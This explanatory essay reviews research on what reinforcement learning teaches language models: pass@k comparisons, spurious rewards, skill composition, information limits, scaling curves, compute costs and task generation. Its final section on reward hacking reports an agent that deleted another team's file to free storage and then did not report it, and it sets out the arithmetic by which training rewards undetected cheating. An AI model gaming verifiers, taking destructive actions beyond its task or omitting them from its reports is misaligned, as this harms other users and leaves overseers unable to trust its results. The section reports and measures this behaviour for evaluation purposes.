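In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, making up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama-3.1-8B. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions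 about images. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
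| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline in pass@256 depends somewhat on the training algorithm. With another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@256 rose by about half a point on both sets, but none of the six algorithms tested raised it by much.

The Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can detect new abilities. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k, because it had learned from a stronger model.

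GRPO's handling of rare successes is a likely cause of the narrowing. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group usually fail and give no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems may make the rare solution rarer. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues got a slightly higher pass@k by using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

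Later tests on small models support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a Qwen model got right only after training, and reports that the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore warns against treating success at a large k (the number of attempts allowed) as proof that a model can reason its way to the answer.

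Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing by reading the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six problems on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

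Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with reinforcement learning, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead for every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. However, an eight-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and it would have penalised the base model if it marked terse or untidy solutions as incomplete.

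Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's rollouts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed ones reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the average advantage is about +1.0 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The model can then replace lucky answers with justified ones, an improvement that ordinary pass@k misses.

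### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to be very informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards and measuring its improvement on MATH-500:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
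| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Answers known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and in the simplest form of the method their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can usefully change in one round, which they argue tilts the updates towards what the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out its reasoning as Python code in 65% of its responses, without running the code. It was right in 60.9% of those responses and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more.

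If the success rates with and without code stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would lift the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, only about 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. The model may also have learned to put its answers in the right format, or become more accurate both with and without code.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the MATH-500 test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a study in which the model received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also cites a third account, in which GRPO's limit is too weak to explain the effect and stronger models of other families can benefit too. *Probe with Participation Trophies*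 (2026) supports a role for earlier training. It reports that two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one trained on five billion more tokens, got different results from identical rollouts and random rewards.

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training text. The other rewards changed that score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A large gain for a Qwen model on an older mathematics test is therefore weak evidence that a training method teaches the model anything. This weakens several cases in the previous section, which relied heavily on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the one-example method on other model families, it often brought no improvement. The sceptics' evidence has the same weakness, because most of the models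 Yue and colleagues tested were also Qwen.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add a more basic objection to papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the starting model with a good prompt, since prompting requires no training. Comparing against a poorly prompted model makes any training look more effective.

### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and often covered only one subject, so they trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Liu's team found that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the starting model had failed despite many attempts. Wen and colleagues note that Liu's team also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

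*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 publicly released models, including ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all the starting models had already learned to reason at length. Yang splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, being right more often among finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeds.

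On physics problems, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from newly solved problems. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points. Eight attempts is also a lenient standard for calling a problem new, since a model that can occasionally solve a problem will often fail all eight. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only 3.5% still counted as new after Yang took more samples or read the solutions.

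A model can score higher after reinforcement learning because it finishes more answers within the token limit, not because it knows more. This accounted for ProRL v2's whole gain in physics at the token limit used in its training. Yang selected problems on which trained models did better than the starting models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% compared with 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

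Yang's results are strong evidence that the released models gained mainly in reliability. They are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could teach a model in a subject where it starts with little ability.

### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that sceptics have used the wrong tests to look for new abilities. In a post on the work, Yuan and colleagues point out that base models, given enough attempts, already do well on the usual tests, which leaves little room for a new ability to show up.

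In one experiment, researchers invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model to apply each one. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had never practised and chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's separate steps. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them either, so the training tasks have to require combining functions.

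Other experiments only partly agree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, it didn't improve, although it could solve each problem separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, by joining existing mathematics problems so that each needed the answer to the one before. Practising on pairs raised the smallest model's score on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%, and the largest model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. These models had probably seen many multi-step problems in pretraining, so the gain may have come from strengthening a skill they already had.

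Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled for this by training a small transformer from scratch only on single steps of an invented symbol puzzle. They then gave it puzzles whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its token limit, so it had to combine several steps into valid shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning, the model failed every puzzle on the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

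They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, to simplify logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit but hardly any longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. On four increasingly difficult sets of 40 longer circuits, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut, and the shortcuts included one that neither the demonstrations nor the training tasks had required. The token limit made these tasks artificially hard, but the researchers checked every step, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

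These findings seem to conflict with the rule that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a formal version of that rule as proof that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. But the rule applies to one problem at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues included easier puzzles in the training, so the model could learn a shortcut on puzzles it sometimes solved and then use it on those it had always failed. Each step starts from something the current model can occasionally do, but after many steps the model may solve problems the original never would.

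Suppose a proof needs 50 correct decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raises the success rate for each decision to 98%, the model completes the long proof 36% of the time. This improvement could count as elicitation, because the base model could already make every individual decision, or as a new ability, because the base model would never have finished the proof in practice.

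There is some evidence that a few decisions matter this much in real mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones. Training had raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%, and replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning, but did not make the important choices often enough.

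### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what text most large models were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

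On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly beyond that range. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 by up to 42%, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training only on problems that were too easy or too hard did not. The sceptics and their critics may therefore both be right about the tasks they tested.

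The model also needed some knowledge of the subject. When the researchers put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1%. Reinforcement learning therefore still needed pretraining text about the setting, though evidently not much.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the relationship between the two kinds of training in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The results fitted

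score = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of compute, C₀, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C. Models with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, and models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text showed the same pattern.

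A shortage of text would therefore both lower the score a model reaches with a given amount of reinforcement learning and slow its further improvement. But the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose as compute budgets grew, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

Pass@16 hardly improved in the larger chess models. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The models may already have been able to find those correct moves through repeated sampling, since a move with a 4% probability has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts.

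The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When the model first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable.

Tests on larger models have begun to appear. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them used for each token. Practice with tools raised the model's success rate on office automation tasks from 14.8% to 27.5%. In programming, the original model often overlooked a requirement or ran checks that missed its mistakes, while the trained model wrote its own tests more often. These changes are mostly better working habits. A higher success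 rate doesn't show whether the original model would have succeeded with more attempts, but on a long task, good habits may determine whether a model finishes.

### Pachocki's case for pretraining

Jakub Pachocki's account of how OpenAI builds its frontier models follows the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. He gives the history of reasoning models as an example. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively after pretraining, and this led the company to train that ability deliberately.

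His evidence from mathematics is more striking. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The company already used reinforcement learning on its earlier reasoning models, which suggests that the better base model made the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts this account but doubts that it shows the cause, because everything about the models was improving at the same time. OpenAI would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to an older base model to separate the two effects.

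Pachocki's view is harder to reconcile with the years before 2026. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, yet its models went from doing poorly on competition mathematics problems to solving most of them. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

He could reply that GPT-4 had those abilities all along. That claim is testable only if we set a minimum success rate for an ability to count. If GPT-4's base model could solve the problems GPT-5.2 can solve once in a thousand attempts, elicitation would be a fair description. If it needed 10¹⁵ attempts, calling this elicitation would no longer mean much, since no one could have found the solutions by sampling. OpenAI could measure where its models fall between these extremes, but not from losses alone.

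Shen and colleagues' formula is consistent with both periods. More reinforcement learning raises the score even if the loss stays fixed, as it nearly did from 2023 to 2025. A lower loss also raises the score without any additional reinforcement learning, as Pachocki believes happened in 2026. But the formula covers only the range where scores rise steadily with compute, and Shen and colleagues expect scores to level off eventually. OpenAI's loss began to fall again before anyone outside the company could tell how close its models' scores were to leveling off.

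## What reinforcement learning needs in place of text

A developer who relies on reinforcement learning needs less new text but more computing power, a steady supply of tasks, and verifiers that are hard to fool. Any of these can also run short, so a developer who gets around the data limit may run into another limit.

### How much a mark can teach

A verifier that only marks rollouts as right or wrong tells the model very little each time. Information theory measures a message in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail mark carries on average

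H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it is only about 0.08, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. Showing the model the correct answer would carry −log₂ p bits, which rises as the answer becomes less likely:

| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail mark | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
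|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

The mark also comes only at the end of a rollout, whereas pretraining gives a signal at every token. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token of pretraining text offers at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 once the model has learned to predict most of the text. A rollout of 10,000 tokens offers at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than those 3 bits. On long programming tasks a model may write a million tokens before it gets a mark, which lowers the bits per token another hundredfold.

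In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero got at most one bit from each of its 5.3 million rollouts about whether its answer was right, which adds up to less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, its 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text provided about 5.5 terabytes, eight million times as much. Yet its AIME score rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning, so counting bits is evidently a poor way to predict how much a model will improve.

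Ord accepts that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. A model gains very little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum, but it nearly always matters whether a solution worked. Partial marks could also carry more than one bit. He suspects that the shortage of information makes models narrower, so that they improve greatly on the tasks they practise but gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that pretraining used to bring.

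*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, develops the point about value. It argues that most of what a model learns in pretraining helps it predict words that have no bearing on whether a task succeeds, whereas a verifier's mark depends only on whether it does. Its evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well in practice than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives a signal at every token of the same text.

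The shortage of bits still matters, according to the essay. A few well-targeted bits can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task, but they could never teach it a language from scratch. Reinforcement learning on harder tasks therefore still needs some text. Developers add a stage of training on text that resembles the work, so that the model already succeeds sometimes when reinforcement learning begins.

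### Scaling curves and ceilings

The largest public study of how fast models improve with more reinforcement learning is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Most of the runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them as training went on.

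The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best recipe. With that value, a model has made 6% of its total gain at a quarter of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. This 16-fold increase in compute brings about 88% of the total gain, and each further percentage point takes more compute than the one before.

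The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Laboratories usually run one copy of the model to write rollouts and another to learn from them, and small differences in rounding mean the two copies assign different probabilities to the same token. Doing the last step of the calculation more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Using larger batches of problems and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, but both slowed early progress. A recipe that does better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one, as with the architectures discussed earlier.

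A larger model also had a much higher ceiling. A mixture-of-experts version of Llama 4 beat the eight-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This fits the evidence from chess that better pretraining makes later practice more productive.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and closely predicted the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first. But nearly all their tests extended a curve to only two or three times the compute used to fit it, so the ceilings are less certain than the forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the levelling off appears so late that most researchers never reach it. Within the range they do reach, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, the paper's forecasts were reliable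 up to twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in programming and planning.

The curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by repeating the same problems, so the 61% ceiling doesn't show what the model would have reached with new problems.

### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that the gains from reinforcement learning took little computation only because laboratories had barely started using it. The argument relies mainly on two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the trained model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, climbing from 20% to 80% would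 take 10,000 times as much training. This estimate fits a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, in which the score rose from 26% to 88% as training grew about 10,000-fold.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used to answer. Matching each tenfold increase in answering compute takes a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Each early GPT model used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before it.

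These increases added little to total compute while reinforcement learning used only a tiny amount. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5-fold. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord expected other laboratories to manage one more tenfold increase with little added compute before reaching "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

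He also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In one example, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain comes through longer answers, but doubts Ord's estimate and doubts that the cost will last. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better recipes can also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI notes that each tenfold increase in compute improved ScaleRL more than twice as much as a standard GRPO recipe. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the climb from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000. ScaleRL's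 runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison shows how much the recipe matters but doesn't provide a corrected estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. Falling prices also help people who can wait more than they help a laboratory trying to solve a problem for the first time.

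There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. If a model learned 10,000 times less from each operation of reinforcement learning than from each operation of pretraining, the whole curve would move to the right but stay just as steep. For the curve to be flatter, the model has to learn less from each operation as training continues. Longer rollouts can cause this. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Reinforcement learning would then need twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, whereas Ord estimates three times as many. A developer could also avoid some of the loss by limiting rollout length.

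Ord's gloomiest conclusion was that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That conclusion depended on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply a few months later. His point about the low starting base is stronger, because it follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the exact slope.

### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning

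Few companies disclose how they divide their training compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

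Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The post also says that this is now true of frontier laboratories in general. A specialised coding model is weak evidence for that, because a company that wants a model to do one kind of work has more reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning than a company whose model must answer questions about everything.

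SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came only from training after pretraining. This matches the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss record.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates how much chip time reinforcement learning uses. When a model writes rollouts one token at a time, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that split its operations equally between the two would use two-thirds of its chip time for reinforcement learning.

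### Why problem sets wear out

More chips help only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed, so a problem stops being useful once the model masters it. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time raised its maximum performance. But this leaves fewer problems, including many that the model never solves.

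Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of new problems on ProRL v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on a large and varied set of problems. Further training on the same set raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 0.49 points. Training on new problems from the researchers' 400 environments raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute, which suggests that the old problems had been limiting the model's improvement.

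Collecting more problems costs money. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build, or about $1.30 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. They were arguing for a rival method, and they give no comparable price for building 400 environments by hand. A frontier laboratory could still easily afford such sums, but any fixed set of problems will eventually be too easy, which is the greater difficulty.

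### Programs that generate tasks

A program that writes new problems at adjustable difficulty avoids this. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built more than 100 such generators for subjects including algebra, geometry, logic and games. Each has a verifier and difficulty settings, such as the number of points in a network or the length of a word. The harder settings challenged the best models of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% on them overall, and its score on the programming tasks was 72 points lower than on the easy settings.

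Unlimited problems would be of little use if a model learned to solve only those problems. To test whether learning transfers, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on one subject and tested it on others. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games also raised its algebra score, but slightly lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles.

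The gains on outside tests were less even. After practising generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A Llama model of the same size improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On school arithmetic, both gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Qwen models have improved on MATH even with random rewards, so the Llama result probably better reflects how much a model learns from the generated problems.

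The order of the problems matters as well. In another experiment, the Qwen model had to spell words backwards. One version started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%, while the other saw words of every length from the beginning. The first version learned faster and performed better at the end, even on the longest words.

Zeng and colleagues' environments also get harder as the model improves. Each has its own range of difficulty and drops the easiest level once the range is wide enough. A model that is good at sorting but poor at Sudoku therefore gets long lists and simple grids.

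The researchers compared adjusting the difficulty with keeping it in a fixed range. When the range was too easy, the model soon mastered the problems and stopped learning. When it was very wide, most problems were unsuitable at any given moment, so many rollouts were wasted. Adjusting the difficulty kept the share of useful problems highest and gave the best results, both on the training environment and on 50 others not used in training. Training on more environments also improved results on those 50.

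People still had to write every generator. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave that job to a language model. They started with about 100 short topics and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight environments for each. In one environment, the program fills a square grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the smallest total along a route from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. For a grid with the rows 1 5 2, 4 1 9 and 3 2 1, the answer is 9, reached by going down, right, down and right. This grid has six possible routes, and a seven-by-seven grid has 924. The verifier finds the smallest total with a few lines of code, while the model being trained has to work it out in words.

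Claude then reviewed the environments for errors, vague questions and loopholes, and revised those that failed. The researchers also had it attempt the problems, and threw out any environment whose harder levels were not actually harder. They kept 418 of roughly 800 environments. After training on 16,000 problems from them, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024. The researchers started from a version of Qwen that already followed instructions, so that little of the gain would come from learning the answer format.

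The BIG-Bench result partly reflects the choice of topics, many of which the researchers drew from that test's own tasks. The AIME result doesn't have this problem, but the score remained low. The study also made a more informative comparison, in which training with verifiers written as code raised the BIG-Bench score by 14% relative to its starting value, while training on answers that Claude had worked out without code raised it by 4%. Claude could write a correct checker for some problems that it couldn't reliably solve, so the method isn't limited to problems that the model writing the tasks can already solve by reasoning.

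If this works with the much stronger models of late 2026, puzzles and mathematical exercises should not be scarce. Laboratories also want models that can do office work, and office tasks are harder to produce.

### The cost of realistic environments

A program can easily check whether an agent has completed a task on a website, such as placing an order. But progress in using websites has been slower than in programming. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes this partly to the task being hard to repeat. A laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and have them all try to add the same feature, but it can't send a thousand agents through the checkout of a real online shop, because the shop would detect and block them. The alternative is to build working copies of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour.

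A reinforcement learning environment for banking has to include almost every step a customer might take. Laboratories publish little about what they spend on such environments, and most of the available information comes from companies that sell them. Scale AI supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's environments business, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). His figures cover one supplier's orders and don't measure the laboratories' budgets.

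Rane also said that models generalise only to some extent from the tasks they practise. That view suits a company that sells environments, because it means that customers need one for every kind of work. The transfer between subjects in *Reasoning Gym* suggests that customers may need fewer, but its puzzles share a good deal of arithmetic, which makes transfer more likely.

### Reward hacking

A large supply of tasks can do harm if the verifiers are unsound, because a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing the intended task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an AI agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A verifier that measured only free space would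 have marked this as a success.

Reinforcement learning encourages such behaviour whenever it gets higher marks on average than honest attempts. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its rollouts and the verifier never notices, while its honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. The average mark is 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The advantage formula then gives cheating an average of +2.4 and honest attempts an average of −0.13, so each update makes cheating more common.

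To remove the incentive in this example, the verifier would have to catch at least 90% of the cheating. If honest attempts succeeded only 1% of the time, it would have to catch at least 99%. Verifiers therefore need to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones a developer needs once the model has mastered the easier ones.

In December 2026 the company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often finished models cheat. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, for 20 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the two ends of the range, 0.8% and 62.8%:

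| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which publish their parameters, were among those that cheated most. iAfrica also reports that Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, although it is developing other safety tests with Nvidia.

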